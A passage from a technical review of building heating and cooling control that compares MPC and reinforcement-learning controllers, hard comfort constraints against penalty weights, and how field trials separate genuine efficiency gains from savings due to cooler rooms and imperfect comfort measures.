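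### Hard and soft limits in the Smart Buildings Challenge

The other November study, *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* by Tai-You Chen and colleagues, uses the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026). Contestants receive six simulated buildings in five climates, and the organisers test each controller on six unseen buildings in five other climates. Each test covers 30 days in five-minute steps.

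The score is the average of

$$0.6\,c_t+0.2\,e_t+0.2\,g_t$$

where c is the comfort loss, e the energy cost and g the carbon emissions, so lower scores are better. Goldfeder and colleagues weight the comfort loss by how many people are in each zone. It grows linearly up to 5 K outside the band and quadratically beyond that, so a controller can't abandon a room for free. The weights are a choice rather than a measurement. Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *The Smart Buildings Control Suite*, which describes the underlying simulator, present them as preferences that a building's operator can set.

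Tai-You Chen and colleagues built two MPC controllers that differed only in how they treated the comfort band. One minimised energy and carbon under a constraint to keep every zone in its band where possible. The other added a linear penalty, in watts per kelvin, for each zone's deviation from its band. At 10,000 W/K, the controller weighted a zone being one degree outside its band the same as 10 kW of modelled consumption.

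They ran both on the 30 training combinations of building and climate, and on 48 new buildings they produced with the contest's generator. Scores here are in thousandths, with the part due to comfort in brackets:

| MPC controller | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 8.50 (0.16) | 11.06 (0.59) |
| Penalty of 100,000 W/K | 8.50 (0.16) | 11.06 (0.59) |
| Penalty of 10,000 W/K | 8.48 (0.16) | 11.49 (1.10) |
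| Penalty of 3,000 W/K | 9.14 (1.04) | 52.97 (44.75) |
| Penalty of 1,000 W/K | 142.2 (137.5) | 630.9 (629.0) |

The largest penalty gave the same results as the constraint. The exact-penalty theorem predicts this, but didn't guarantee it here because the controllers also had to decide whether to switch equipment on or off. On the training buildings, a penalty of 3,000 W/K looked tolerable, with a score 7.5% worse than the constraint's. At 1,000 W/K, comfort was much worse and the score was almost 17 times as high.

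The same results give an estimate of the shadow price in the contest's own units. Reducing the penalty from 10,000 to 3,000 W/K on the training buildings raised the comfort part of the score by 0.88. Dividing by the comfort weight of 0.6 gives an increase of 1.47 in the comfort loss itself. The energy and carbon part fell by 0.22, so

$$\frac{0.22}{1.47}\approx 0.15$$

The contest's comfort weight of 0.6 is about four times this price, so a controller that optimised the scoring formula well would hardly ever give up comfort to save energy, even though the formula appears to allow it.

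Going further, from 3,000 to 1,000 W/K, saved only about 0.015 per unit of comfort loss, a tenth as much. The quadratic part of the comfort loss exaggerates the difference, but the pattern is the same as in the heat-pump house, where the last violations were the most expensive to remove.

The ranking reverses when comfort is given a low enough weight. Tai-You Chen and colleagues rescored the same training runs with smaller comfort weights, which is a fair test because the MPC controllers never used the score. At a comfort weight of 0.2, the hard constraint was still as good as the best penalty. At 0.06, which is below the shadow price, the controller with a penalty of 3,000 W/K scored 1.8% better than the constraint. At 0.006, the controller with a penalty of 1,000 W/K scored 28% better than the constraint. An owner who cared so little about comfort would waste energy by enforcing the band.

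### A weight that didn't transfer

A designer choosing a penalty from the training results would pick 10,000 W/K, which scored 0.2% better than the constraint. On the 48 unseen buildings, the same penalty scored 3.9% worse than the constraint on average. It saved a little energy but nearly doubled the comfort part of the score. The results varied widely, and the penalty did more than 1% worse in only six of the 48 buildings. It did 11.6% worse in Phoenix and 4.9% worse in Minneapolis, but matched the constraint in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore.

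A smaller penalty of 3,000 W/K was 7.5% worse in training but 379% worse on the new buildings. On the contest's own hidden buildings, however, the hard constraint and the 10,000 W/K penalty scored almost the same, at 0.01185 and 0.01184. A tuned weight may therefore transfer well to one set of buildings and badly to another, and the designer can't tell which from the training scores.

Tai-You Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to higher shadow prices in some of the new buildings. This is true of the threshold inside their controller, but less clearly so of the shadow price in the contest's units. On the unseen buildings, moving from the hard constraint to 10,000 W/K saved about 0.09 for each unit of comfort loss, less than the 0.15 estimated from the training buildings. By the contest's values, the controller could have kept the comfort it gave up with little loss elsewhere.

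The difference may arise because the controller planned only one five-minute step at a time. Suppose a room stores 0.25 kWh per degree and loses 100 W for each degree it is warmer than outdoors. Keeping it one degree warmer takes an extra 100 W, but raising it by one degree within a single step takes 3,000 W. A one-step controller doesn't count the benefit in later steps, so it heats the room only if its penalty exceeds 3,000 W/K, instead of 100 W/K. With a penalty of 1,000 W/K, it never heats the room.

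A room twice as large would need about twice the penalty, so a penalty tuned on small rooms could fail in large ones even if people valued comfort equally in both. A longer horizon might lower these thresholds and make them more alike, but they would still depend on insulation, climate and equipment. For an MPC controller going into hundreds of buildings, the constraint has a practical advantage because nobody has to find a weight that works in all of them.

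### Fixed, adaptive and projected learners

Tai-You Chen and colleagues then trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. The policy chose the airflow and reheat for each zone, while the search used in the MPC controllers set the central air handlers. One network served all the zones, so it could work in a building of any size.

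The fixed-penalty version used the contest's score as its reward. The Lagrangian version started from the same reward but adjusted the comfort penalty to meet a small target for violations. The projected version applied the comfort band to each action.

The researchers tested the policies for seven simulated days in each of four held-out scenarios. The table shows total loss in thousandths, with comfort loss in brackets:

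| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 150,000 | 68.8 (11.3) | 67.1 (8.7) | 54.0 (0.12) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

Projection performed better early in training because the policy didn't have to learn to keep rooms comfortable. After 50,000 steps, the other two versions had about 150 times as much comfort loss. With projection, training could go toward saving energy, while about half of the other versions' early improvement came from learning to meet the comfort requirement.

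By 1.2 million steps, the Lagrangian version had narrowly overtaken the projected version. Its two runs scored 34 and 41, while both projected runs scored 40. By 3 million steps the gap was clear, with the Lagrangian runs at 21 and 35 and the projected runs at 58 and 56. The projected policies kept rooms as comfortable as before but used much more energy and emitted more carbon. The cause is unknown, but Tai-You Chen and colleagues suggest that PPO may have attributed the projected action's results to the policy's original action. For example, if the policy chose a 20% valve opening and the projection changed it to 35%, PPO would learn about 20% from what happened at 35%.

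The fixed-penalty policy never learned to meet the requirement reliably. Its comfort loss fell until 400,000 steps, then rose almost to where it had started. Lower energy use offset the increase, so the total score hardly changed. The contest's comfort weight is about four times the estimated shadow price, and a perfect optimiser with that reward would have kept the rooms comfortable. The problem was therefore in the learning rather than the weight. One possible reason is that every zone received the same building-wide reward, so a cold room had little effect on the reward used to train its own valve's control.

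Fixed penalties don't always fail this way. In the heat-pump house, SAC with a weight of 2 had 78% less violation than the conventional baseline. That house had only one zone, and Liebeskind and colleagues chose the training settings by running 128 trials at each weight. Tai-You Chen and colleagues controlled many zones with mostly default settings. Their result suggests that training a large building's controller on a single shared reward is risky, but it doesn't show that a fixed weight can't work.

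The Lagrangian result also needs careful interpretation, because the penalty weight did not settle at a suitable value in either study. In the heat-pump house, it rose to its cap in every run. In the contest, it was still rising after 3 million steps, at 61 in one run and 50 in the other. Training violations fell below the target only when the simulated building was almost empty.

The Lagrangian policy may therefore have performed better only because its penalty became much larger. Tai-You Chen and colleagues didn't train a policy with a fixed multiplier of about 50, which would test this. Liebeskind and colleagues ran a similar test with a fixed weight of 100. With DDPG, the fixed weight gave 7.5 fewer kelvin-hours of violation than the Lagrangian version for about the same energy. With SAC, the Lagrangian version used 9.3% less energy but had 3.7 more kelvin-hours of violation. Adapting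 the weight had no consistent advantage in these tests over fixing it at its final value.

On the contest's public leaderboard, the policies trained for 1.2 million steps scored 0.0354 with the Lagrangian penalty, 0.0499 with projection and 0.0585 with the fixed penalty. Hard-constrained MPC scored 0.01185, about a third of the best learned policy's score. Choosing MPC over a learned policy mattered more in this contest than choosing between a weight and a constraint, unlike in the heat-pump house at a weight of 2.

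### Choosing between them

For MPC, a hard constraint does as well as the best weight, and needs no tuning, if comfort is worth more than its shadow price throughout the building's normal operation. If comfort is sometimes worth less than its shadow price, a suitable weight saves energy by allowing comfort violations at those times.

Both conditions can occur in the same house. Someone willing to use up to 2 kWh to avoid a kelvin-hour of violation should use 0.4 kWh to avoid an ordinary violation but not 13 kWh to avoid the last few. A weight of 2 kWh per kelvin-hour represents that preference, but a hard comfort band doesn't. The owner can still add a hard minimum at a lower temperature to protect the pipes or a frail resident, because warmth at that point is worth far more than the energy it is likely to require.

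The evidence for this rule comes mainly from MPC. Tai-You Chen and colleagues tested the rescored weights and the transfer of a tuned penalty only with MPC, and neither study tested whether a learned policy's weight tuned on some buildings works on others. With learned policies, the choice of method also affects whether training succeeds. Projection is the best supported choice when a good building model exists and training has to be short, or when people will occupy the building while the controller learns. A Lagrangian penalty did better after long training in simulation, where early violations harm nobody, but that result comes from only two runs.

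## Whether energy savings come from better control or from less comfort

A controller can cut a heating bill by running the equipment more efficiently or by letting the rooms get colder. The second only requires turning down a thermostat, but the percentage saved doesn't show which one happened. Aswani, Krioukov and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes*, give the example of a controller that is identical to the manufacturer's except that it turns the HVAC off at night. It saves a lot of energy, but only because it has a different comfort setting.

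Some misspecified rewards are hard to notice in a field trial. If a reward gives comfort too little weight, the house goes cold and uses less energy, and the trial looks like a success unless the researchers also account for indoor temperature.

### Separating the two kinds of saving

In winter, the energy a house uses for heating each day follows roughly a straight line:

$$E=\beta\,(T_{\text{in}}-T_{\text{out}}-x_0)$$

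Here x₀ is the number of degrees by which sunshine, people and appliances warm the house, and β is the heating energy needed for each further degree. More efficient control lowers β, whereas letting the house cool saves energy through a lower indoor temperature.

Researchers have to correct for the weather, because otherwise a controller tested in a mild week would look better than it is. If they compare days with the same outdoor temperature, a controller gets credit for lowering either β or the indoor temperature. If they compare days with the same difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, it gets credit only for lowering β.

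### Three controllers in the Indiana house

*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* reports both comparisons for the occupied house in Indiana. MPC alternated with the ordinary thermostat in the winter of 2022–23. Ibex-RL, which first imitated the thermostat and then adjusted itself, ran from 23 January to 23 February 2025. Mulayim and colleagues kept only days without communication faults on which one controller ran for at least 20 hours. That left 23 days each for MPC and Ibex-RL and 65 for the thermostat.

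These are the savings relative to the thermostat, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Adjusted for | MPC | Ibex-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4) |
| Indoor–outdoor difference | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |

All four savings are statistically significant. The learned controller saved more on the first measure and MPC saved more on the second, but neither difference is significant (p = 0.80 and p = 0.25). An earlier version of the analysis concluded that MPC was better, based on comfort-adjusted savings of 12.7% for MPC and 7.3% for the learned controller, but the later tests don't support that conclusion.

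The learned controller also ran two winters later than the thermostat it was compared with. Adjusting for temperature doesn't correct for a sunnier or windier month, or for changes in how people used the house.

The house averaged 19.9 °C under the thermostat, 19.1 °C under MPC and 18.3 °C under Ibex-RL. The fitted lines give an estimate of how much energy each controller saved through these lower temperatures. On a day that averages 0 °C outdoors, the thermostat would use about 51.6 kWh. MPC would save 9.4 kWh, with 5.8 kWh from more efficient operation and 3.6 kWh from the cooler house. Ibex-RL would save 11.6 kWh, but 7.5 kWh of that would come from the cooler house. Lower temperatures therefore account for almost two thirds of Ibex-RL's saving and a little over a third of MPC's.

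The same lines show how much energy an ordinary thermostat would have used at lower settings. At 17.6 °C, it would have used as little energy as Ibex-RL did at 18.3 °C, so the learned controller's advantage over the thermostat was about 0.7 °C of extra warmth for the same energy. MPC's advantage was about 1 °C. Without any new software, turning the thermostat down to 17 °C would have saved 29%, more than either advanced controller did.

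### Savings that the adjustment misses

Comparing days with the same indoor–outdoor temperature difference only partly removes the effect of a cooler house, because an inefficient backup heater turns on when the heat pump can't meet demand. Suppose the house needs 10 kW of heat on a very cold day, and the heat pump can deliver 9 kW using 4.5 kW of electricity. The backup heater supplies the last kilowatt, bringing electricity use to 5.5 kW. If the controller lets the house cool until it needs only 9 kW of heat, the backup heater stays off and electricity use falls to 4.5 kW. Heat demand has fallen by 10% but electricity use by 18%, and an analyst using this comparison would attribute the extra saving to better operation.

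Some of the energy savings in the original MPC trial probably came from keeping the house cooler. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (Pergantis, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on days with similar indoor–outdoor temperature differences, MPC cut the backup heater's energy use from 15.7 to 9.7 kWh a day. The paper lists lower indoor setpoints as one of the reasons.

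MPC also saved energy through better control. It sometimes heated the house before a period of high demand, and it raised the temperature gradually in the morning. On one day with the ordinary thermostat, the setting jumped from 20 °C to 22 °C at 6 a.m., which turned on the backup heater. Pergantis and colleagues compare that day with a colder one on which MPC used 27% less energy. But the occupants had requested temperatures from MPC that were two degrees lower than the thermostat's settings, so gentler heating can't account for the whole 27%.

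### Why the house was cooler

MPC kept temperatures lower by design. Every 12 hours, it tried a range of weights on discomfort and chose the lowest one that kept the predicted average PPD below 10%. It then multiplied that weight by 1.1 for the day and 0.2 for the night. The thermostat's average PPD was well below 10%, so under this rule MPC gave up some comfort whenever doing so saved energy. MPC's average PPD was almost exactly at the 10% limit.

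The learned controller's temperatures are harder to justify. Its PPD peaked at 29%, although the prices in its reward strongly favoured warmth. Much of the problem was its cold start. The internal cost function that Ibex-RL planned with penalised the squared temperature error, with weight O, and the squared heating power, with weight R. Suppose the house would end the hour D degrees below its target without heating, and each kilowatt warms it by g degrees. For a single step, the cheapest plan leaves a shortfall of

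$$d=D\,\frac{R}{R+O\,g^2}$$

If D is 2 °C and g is 1, a temperature weight of one twentieth of R leaves the house 1.9 °C too cold. With equal weights the shortfall is 1 °C, and it almost disappears when R is close to zero.

The controller's weight on temperature started close to zero, and the first discomfort report came on the second day, after the indoor temperature had dropped. As the controller raised that weight, its weight on heat-pump power fell rapidly towards zero. Both changes should have made the house warmer.

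The rule against setpoints below 17 °C was most useful in those first days, when the internal cost function gave the controller almost no incentive to heat. It also limited how much energy the controller could save by sacrificing comfort. According to the fitted line for the thermostat, lowering its average temperature by 2.9 °C to that minimum would have saved nearly 15 kWh a day.

The cold start doesn't explain everything, because the controller could still choose a daytime setpoint of 19 °C on a cold day when the occupants wanted 20 °C. This may be because the heat pump was already at its limit, so the last degree would have required backup heat, which the controller had learned to avoid.

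A month-long average therefore combines the first days, when the controller gave comfort very little weight, with later days, when it gave comfort much more. Mulayim and colleagues suggest that a longer trial might have improved comfort. It would probably also have reduced the saving, at least on the measure that includes savings from cooler rooms.

### Whether the occupants minded

A cooler house isn't always less comfortable. In the MPC trial, the researchers surveyed the two occupants periodically. At least one of them was uncomfortable in 4.8% of 793 hours with MPC and 4.6% of 724 hours without it, even though the house was roughly a degree cooler with MPC. Some of the heat that the thermostat supplied may have added little to the occupants' comfort.

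During the learned controller's trial, the occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable. They did so three times in 30 days, first on the second day and then on 13 and 15 February. The last two times, it was −11 °C and 0 °C outdoors, and the house was at the 18 °C they had requested.

These three reports can't be compared with the MPC survey. Discomfort in 4.8% of 793 hours is about 38 hours, but people are more likely to mention mild discomfort when asked than to report it unprompted.

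The occupants' stated preferences also make it harder to tell how much comfort the controllers gave up. The requested temperatures averaged 19.5 °C over a day. By that standard, the thermostat overheated the house by 0.4 °C, MPC underheated it by the same amount, and Ibex-RL underheated it by 1.2 °C. An efficient controller should get credit for removing unwanted heat. But the occupants had chosen the thermostat's settings themselves, and the complaints at 18 °C suggest they may have wanted more warmth than they asked for.

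### One MPC trial, three savings figures

Pergantis and colleagues reported that MPC saved 18.7% after adjusting for the indoor–outdoor temperature difference, with a confidence interval of 13.1 to 24.1%. Mulayim and colleagues later made a similar adjustment for the same controller and house and found savings of 11.3%. The first analysis compared MPC with 11 days from the test period and data from past years, while the second used 65 thermostat days from a single winter and fewer MPC days. The intervals overlap, so the results are compatible, but an owner would expect quite different savings depending on which result they saw.

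The third figure is a 28.3% saving in heating costs over a whole winter. To estimate it, Pergantis and colleagues assumed that the house would be 20.7 °C under the thermostat and about 0.7 to 1.7 °C cooler under MPC. The electricity price was constant, so the percentage savings in energy and cost should be the same. This figure is nearly ten percentage points higher than the 18.7% figure because it includes the saving from keeping the rooms cooler.

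The first number estimates how much better MPC ran the equipment, and the second estimates what the household would pay. Both are reasonable to report, but it would be misleading to cite the second as evidence that MPC is 28% more efficient.

### Savings in 104 field papers

The Indiana trials were more careful than most. Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 104 field papers on MPC and RL and found that 71% used test protocols that may give unreliable estimates. They excluded tests that compared a controller with a simulated baseline, controlled only a small part of a building, or lasted less than a week, which left 53 of the original 206 tests.

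In those tests, the average saving in energy costs was 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, with longer tests counting for more. The average saving in energy use was 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings. The cost and energy averages come from different sets of tests because some papers reported only one of the two. Only 9% of the original papers reported confidence intervals.

Lost comfort can most clearly produce a false energy saving when a controller runs only part of a building. If the controller lets one room cool, heat flows in from the rooms next door, which then need more heating, but the researchers count only the energy used in the controlled room. Among commercial tests with a measured baseline, those that controlled part of a building reported average energy savings of 27%, compared with 13% for those that controlled all of it.

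*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) gives the example of a simulated building during five cold days in Indiana. An advanced controller runs a quarter of the floor area, and ordinary control keeps the rest at a constant temperature. The advanced controller may let its zone deviate from the usual temperature by up to 1 °C when people are home and awake, and by up to 2 °C at other times. It keeps the zone at the lower limit most of the time.

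| Heating cost over five days | Ordinary control | Advanced control in one zone |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled zone | $10.17 | $8.34 |
| Rest of the building | $30.49 | $31.70 |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 |

The controlled zone appears to save $1.83, or 18%. The building as a whole saves $0.62, which is only 1.5%.

The size of the error depends on the walls. If energy prices change slowly, and a unit of heat costs the same in both zones, then

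$$\frac{\text{overestimate}}{\text{true saving}}=\frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}}$$

where α₁₂ is how easily heat passes between the two zones and α₁₀ is how easily it passes from the controlled zone to the outdoors. In the example these are 90 and 45 watts per degree, so the overestimate is twice the true saving. A room with no outside walls, floor or roof has an α₁₀ of zero, and any apparent saving there is entirely false.

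Khabbazi and Kircher count 46 papers on field tests that controlled only part of a commercial building, and none explicitly corrected its savings for heat from neighbouring rooms. They propose a correction based on the zones' temperatures and estimates of how easily heat flows between zones.

However, the correction doesn't separate savings due to efficiency from savings due to reduced comfort. In the model, heat costs the same at a given moment whichever controller requests it, so a controller that kept the zone at its usual temperature would save nothing. Even the true saving of $0.62 comes from changing the room temperature, mostly by lowering it.

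Short tests can hide lost comfort in another way. A building's walls and furniture store heat, and a controller that lets the rooms cool uses up some of it. If the test ends before the building warms up again, the ordinary controller has to replace the missing heat, and the test wrongly counts the energy needed to do so as a saving by the advanced controller.

Pergantis and colleagues estimate that the Indiana house stores about 6.5 kWh of heat per °C in its air and surfaces. If a test ended 1 °C cooler than it began, the heat pump would therefore need about 2.6 kWh of electricity to replace the lost heat. That is roughly 5% of the heating energy for a single day at 0 °C, but less than 0.2% of a month's. The amount could be much larger in a concrete building, which stores more heat per degree.

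In residential tests that had measured baselines and met the floor-area rules, reported cost savings averaged 57% for tests shorter than a week and 22% for longer ones. Stored heat probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Results from short tests also vary more by chance, and unusually large savings may be easier to publish.

The main weakness of simulated baselines is model error. Pergantis and colleagues note that even the best building models often misjudge energy use by 15% or more, about as much as the savings researchers want to measure. Lost comfort can contribute to the error if the simulated thermostat keeps the rooms warmer than the real one would have.

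None of the review's three criteria requires the two controllers to provide equal comfort. The original MPC trial in the Indiana house meets all three, since it lasted 33 days, covered the whole house and used a measured baseline. The review lists the trial's cost saving as 28%, the figure that includes savings from cooler rooms. The averages of 16% and 13% are more trustworthy than the unfiltered ones, but they may still include savings from reduced comfort.

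There is other evidence that comfort settings affect reported savings. In an earlier Danish house trial that Pergantis and colleagues reviewed, wider temperature bands led to larger savings. Of the 12 residential trials in their review, this was the only one that reported on the occupants' comfort during testing.

### Tests that hold comfort equal

Aswani and colleagues recommend giving the controllers being compared the same target temperatures, permitted deviations and airflow limits, then testing separately for differences in energy use and comfort. In a large building at the University of California, Berkeley, they compared the default controller with a schedule for room temperatures and reheating, and with learning-based model predictive control (MPC) that chose the supply air temperature.

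The MPC version used an estimated 1.53 MWh less energy a day, a statistically significant reduction, with no significant change in comfort. The schedule used an estimated 1.16 MWh less a day, which was not quite significant (p = 0.08), and it significantly changed how comfort varied with the outdoor temperature. Comparing energy use alone would have missed this difference in comfort.

Failing to find a difference in comfort doesn't prove that comfort was equal, especially in a short trial with little data. A stricter test would set an acceptable difference in advance, such as 0.2 °C, and require researchers to show that the actual difference was smaller.

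Comfort also has to be measured against what the occupants wanted. Aswani and colleagues measure how far each room is from its setpoint, which works if both controllers use the same setpoints, but a supervisory controller can change them. When Ibex-RL set 19 °C on a cold day and the house reached it, this measure would have recorded a deviation of zero, even though the occupants had asked for 20 °C.

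Researchers can compare a chiller plant's energy use across hours with the same cooling demand. Luo and colleagues did this in the DeepMind trials, so a controller would have gained no advantage by delivering less cooling. This makes the 9% and 13% savings better evidence of efficient operation than if the comparison had been based on weather alone.

For a house, the most direct check would be to run the ordinary thermostat at the average temperature the learned controller maintained. In Indiana, that would have meant alternating Ibex-RL with a thermostat that averaged 18.3 °C, running each for several weeks in the same winter. The thermostat would also have needed to match the learned controller's daily temperature pattern, since a cool night and a cool evening don't affect people equally. Any energy the learned controller still saved would then have come from running the equipment better.

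## Whether measured comfort is the comfort occupants feel

Comparing the energy use of two controllers at the same indoor temperature is fair only if the same temperature means the same comfort. A thermometer measures the temperature of the air around it, but comfort also depends on sunlight, air movement, humidity and clothing. A reward can include only what the building's sensors measure or what the reward's designers assume, so every comfort term is a proxy for how people feel.

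The most common proxy for comfort compares the air temperature at one sensor with a fixed band. Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024), in *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, used this proxy in a small office run by ETH Zurich. Predicted percentage of dissatisfied (PPD) covers more of what affects comfort, but calculating it usually relies on assumed values. Zhang, Zhang and Lam (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Method for Model-based Optimal Control of HVAC Systems*, calculated it for an office in Pittsburgh by assuming that everyone wore winter indoor clothing, did light office work and sat in air moving at 0.137 metres per second. Other rewards use measurements taken further from the occupants, such as the temperature of air before it reaches a room.

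### Scoring comfort by the supply air

Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020), in *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings*, designed a controller for a three-storey university building with offices, classrooms and a gymnasium. A central air handler supplies air at a moderate temperature, and separate units in each zone then heat or cool it to the temperature the occupants have set. The learned controller chooses only the setpoint for the central supply air, which it can change by up to 2 °F every half hour. Its comfort score is

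$$C=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{\Delta+1} & \text{if } \Delta\le 10\\[6pt] -\Delta & \text{if } \Delta>10\end{cases}$$

where Δ is the gap, in °F, between the supply-air setpoint and the building's average preferred room temperature.

This formula doesn't include room temperature. If a zone's own unit breaks down and the room reaches 85 °F (about 29 °C), the comfort score is still perfect as long as the supply air matches the average preference. The average can also be a temperature nobody wants. If half the building asks for 68 °F and the other half for 76 °F, the score is highest at 72 °F.

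The score also has an odd shape. It halves between an exact match and a 1 °F difference, but falls by less than 0.08 between differences of 5 and 10 °F. Just past 10 °F, it drops from 0.09 to below −10.

The proxy is more reasonable than it looks, because the zone units still control the rooms. Occupants would notice a poor choice of supply air only if those units couldn't compensate for it. The energy part of the reward also counts the zone units' energy use, so the controller loses reward if it sends out cold air that they have to reheat. A version of the controller that Naug and colleagues never updated sent out such air in autumn. Over 31 weeks, it used on average 55% more heating energy than the building's old rules did, while a version retrained every week used 7% less.

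Naug and colleagues describe the retrained controller's setpoints as closer to the comfort conditions that occupants required. But they calculated this with models fitted to past data, and the building had no indoor humidity or occupancy sensors. The results show that the setpoint was closer to the average preference, which is weak evidence that anyone felt better.

### How well PMV and PPD match people's reports

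PMV predicted people's thermal sensation less accurately than a simple model that used only air temperature, even though PMV uses air temperature along with other inputs. Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues compared the two in *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV–PPD model using the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II* (2019), using a large international collection of comfort surveys. PMV matched the sensation that people reported only 34% of the time, and its average error was about one point on the seven-point scale.

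Some of these errors are unavoidable, because an average vote can be right for a group and still wrong for many people in it. But PPD is meant to describe a group, and Cheung and colleagues found that it didn't predict the share of dissatisfied people either.

Assuming inputs instead of measuring them adds to the error. In a room at 22 °C with 60% humidity and nearly still air, the standard PMV equation gives an office worker in winter indoor clothing a PMV of about 0.15 and a PPD of 5.5%. An office worker in light summer clothing has a PMV of about −0.75 and a PPD of 17%. Cooling the air by three or four degrees would produce the same change for the person in winter clothing. A controller that assumes winter clothing would score the room as nearly ideal for both.

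The Indiana house allows a small check of PPD against real occupants. Average PPD there was 7.3% under the ordinary thermostat and 9.9% under MPC. If each of the two occupants had been dissatisfied that often, at least one would have been uncomfortable 7% to 15% of the time with the thermostat and 10% to 20% with MPC, depending on how often both were uncomfortable at once. In the surveys, the figures were only 4.6% and 4.8%, so PPD overestimated both the occupants' discomfort and how much it rose under MPC.

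Reports from two people can't refute a formula for large groups, and the two might not have reported mild dissatisfaction as discomfort. Their stated preferences weren't a reliable guide either, since two of the three complaints about the learned controller came at the 18 °C they had requested. Still, a designer who used a PPD limit of 10% to decide how far the house could cool would have been relying on a poor predictor of these two people's comfort.

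### Four field trials

The ETH Zurich trial took place in a 23 m² office with one or two workers, where chilled water runs through the ceiling. Every five minutes, the controller chose how far to open the water valve. During scheduled hours, its penalty for each step was

$$2.1\,E+\big[\max(0,\,22-T)+\max(0,\,T-24)\big]^2$$

where E is the cooling energy in kilowatt-hours and T is the room temperature. Being 1 °C outside the band for one step incurred the same penalty as using 0.48 kWh, more than nine times what the ceiling could deliver in that time at the start of the trial.

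Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, tested a controller in a 60 m² room at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The room had six desks, with heated mannequins in place of people. For each 15-minute step, the reward subtracted the electricity used, in kWh, and 2.5 for each degree outside a band of 21 to 22.5 °C. Electricity use was at most about 0.25 kWh a step, so a temperature a tenth of a degree outside the band reduced the reward about as much as the highest electricity use.

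The weights in both trials therefore strongly favoured comfort. If the occupants of such rooms were uncomfortable, the fault in the reward would more likely be in how it measured comfort than in the weights.

Zhang and Lam (2018), in *Practical implementation and evaluation of deep reinforcement learning control for a radiant heating system*, ran a controller for three months in a Pittsburgh office with about 20 regular occupants. The controller set the temperature of the hot water supplied to heaters built into the window frames. The reward developed for this office combined heating energy with the predicted percentage of dissatisfied occupants (PPD). Occupants could send their preferences to the controller through a phone app.

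The fourth trial, reported in *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control and reinforcement learning–based control* (2024), compared a learned controller with conventional control and with Guideline 36 at a test facility in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Guideline 36 is a set of standard control rules published by ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers. The trial probably used the two-storey building with ten office zones where Oak Ridge National Laboratory had earlier tested Guideline 36.

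| Trial | Setting | Main comfort result | Main energy result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich (Silvestri and colleagues) | Occupied office; 6 baseline days, 7 weeks of RL | Violations 68–69% lower | Cooling 9% lower with one version, higher with another |
| Berkeley (Guo and colleagues) | Room with mannequins; 22 baseline days, 9 days of RL | Temperature near setpoint on mild days, too warm on a hot day | 16.8% lower on mild days |
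| Pittsburgh (Zhang and Lam) | Occupied office; 3 months of RL | None in the headline results | Heating demand 16.6–18.2% lower |
| Oak Ridge (*Energy performance evaluation*) | Test building | None in the headline results | HVAC energy 66% lower |

Only the ETH Zurich trial gives a percentage change in comfort violations, and that figure is less certain than it looks. The six baseline days were all in late June, while the learned controllers ran in July and August. Silvestri and colleagues adjusted each day's violations and cooling for the weather by multiplying them by

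$$\eta_d=\frac{\overline{T}_{\text{out}}}{T_{\text{out},d}}\times\frac{\overline{Q}_{\text{sol}}}{Q_{\text{sol},d}}$$

where the bars mark averages over the trial. On a day with average temperature and half the average sunshine, this doubles the recorded violations. The office wouldn't necessarily have been twice as far outside its band on a sunnier day, and with so few baseline days, one cloudy day could noticeably change the comparison. A drop of two thirds is large enough that the learned controllers probably did hold the band better, but the exact percentage means little.

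We also can't tell how the workers felt from the fact that the controller held the temperature band better. On three hot days in August, it kept the office at around 24 °C, the top of the band, and the temperature rose about another half a degree late in the working day. Silvestri and colleagues attribute the rise to the weather and the ceiling's limited cooling power. The reward did not favor 23 °C over 24 °C, and the paper reports no survey of whether the workers did.

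On one of those days, the occupants opened the door to a neighbouring room that was at about 22 °C. The office cooled sharply and the controller closed its valve. The paper presents this as successful adaptation, and it was successful by the terms of the reward. But people sometimes open a door because they are too hot. If that was the reason here, the occupants' response to discomfort improved the comfort score and reduced the cooling energy counted against the controller, even though the cool air came from next door.

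At Oak Ridge, the learned controller used 66% less energy than conventional control. Guideline 36 saved 45% without any learning, so the learned controller used about 38% less energy than the best conventional rules in the field tests. In a simulated year, that advantage fell to 21%. With savings this large, it is important to know whether the rooms stayed equally comfortable.

The Pittsburgh trial had the most people and the longest test, but few of them used the app. In an earlier simulation of the same office, the version Zhang and colleagues considered best used 15% less heat than the existing controls, while average PPD rose from 9.5% to 11.7%. They describe comfort as only slightly worse, but 11.7% exceeds the usual limit of 10%. Their reward also reached its lowest value once PPD passed 20%, so a room predicted to leave 60% of people dissatisfied scored no worse than one at 25%. The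 same kind of flat penalty made learning harder in the hotel.

### What went wrong at Berkeley

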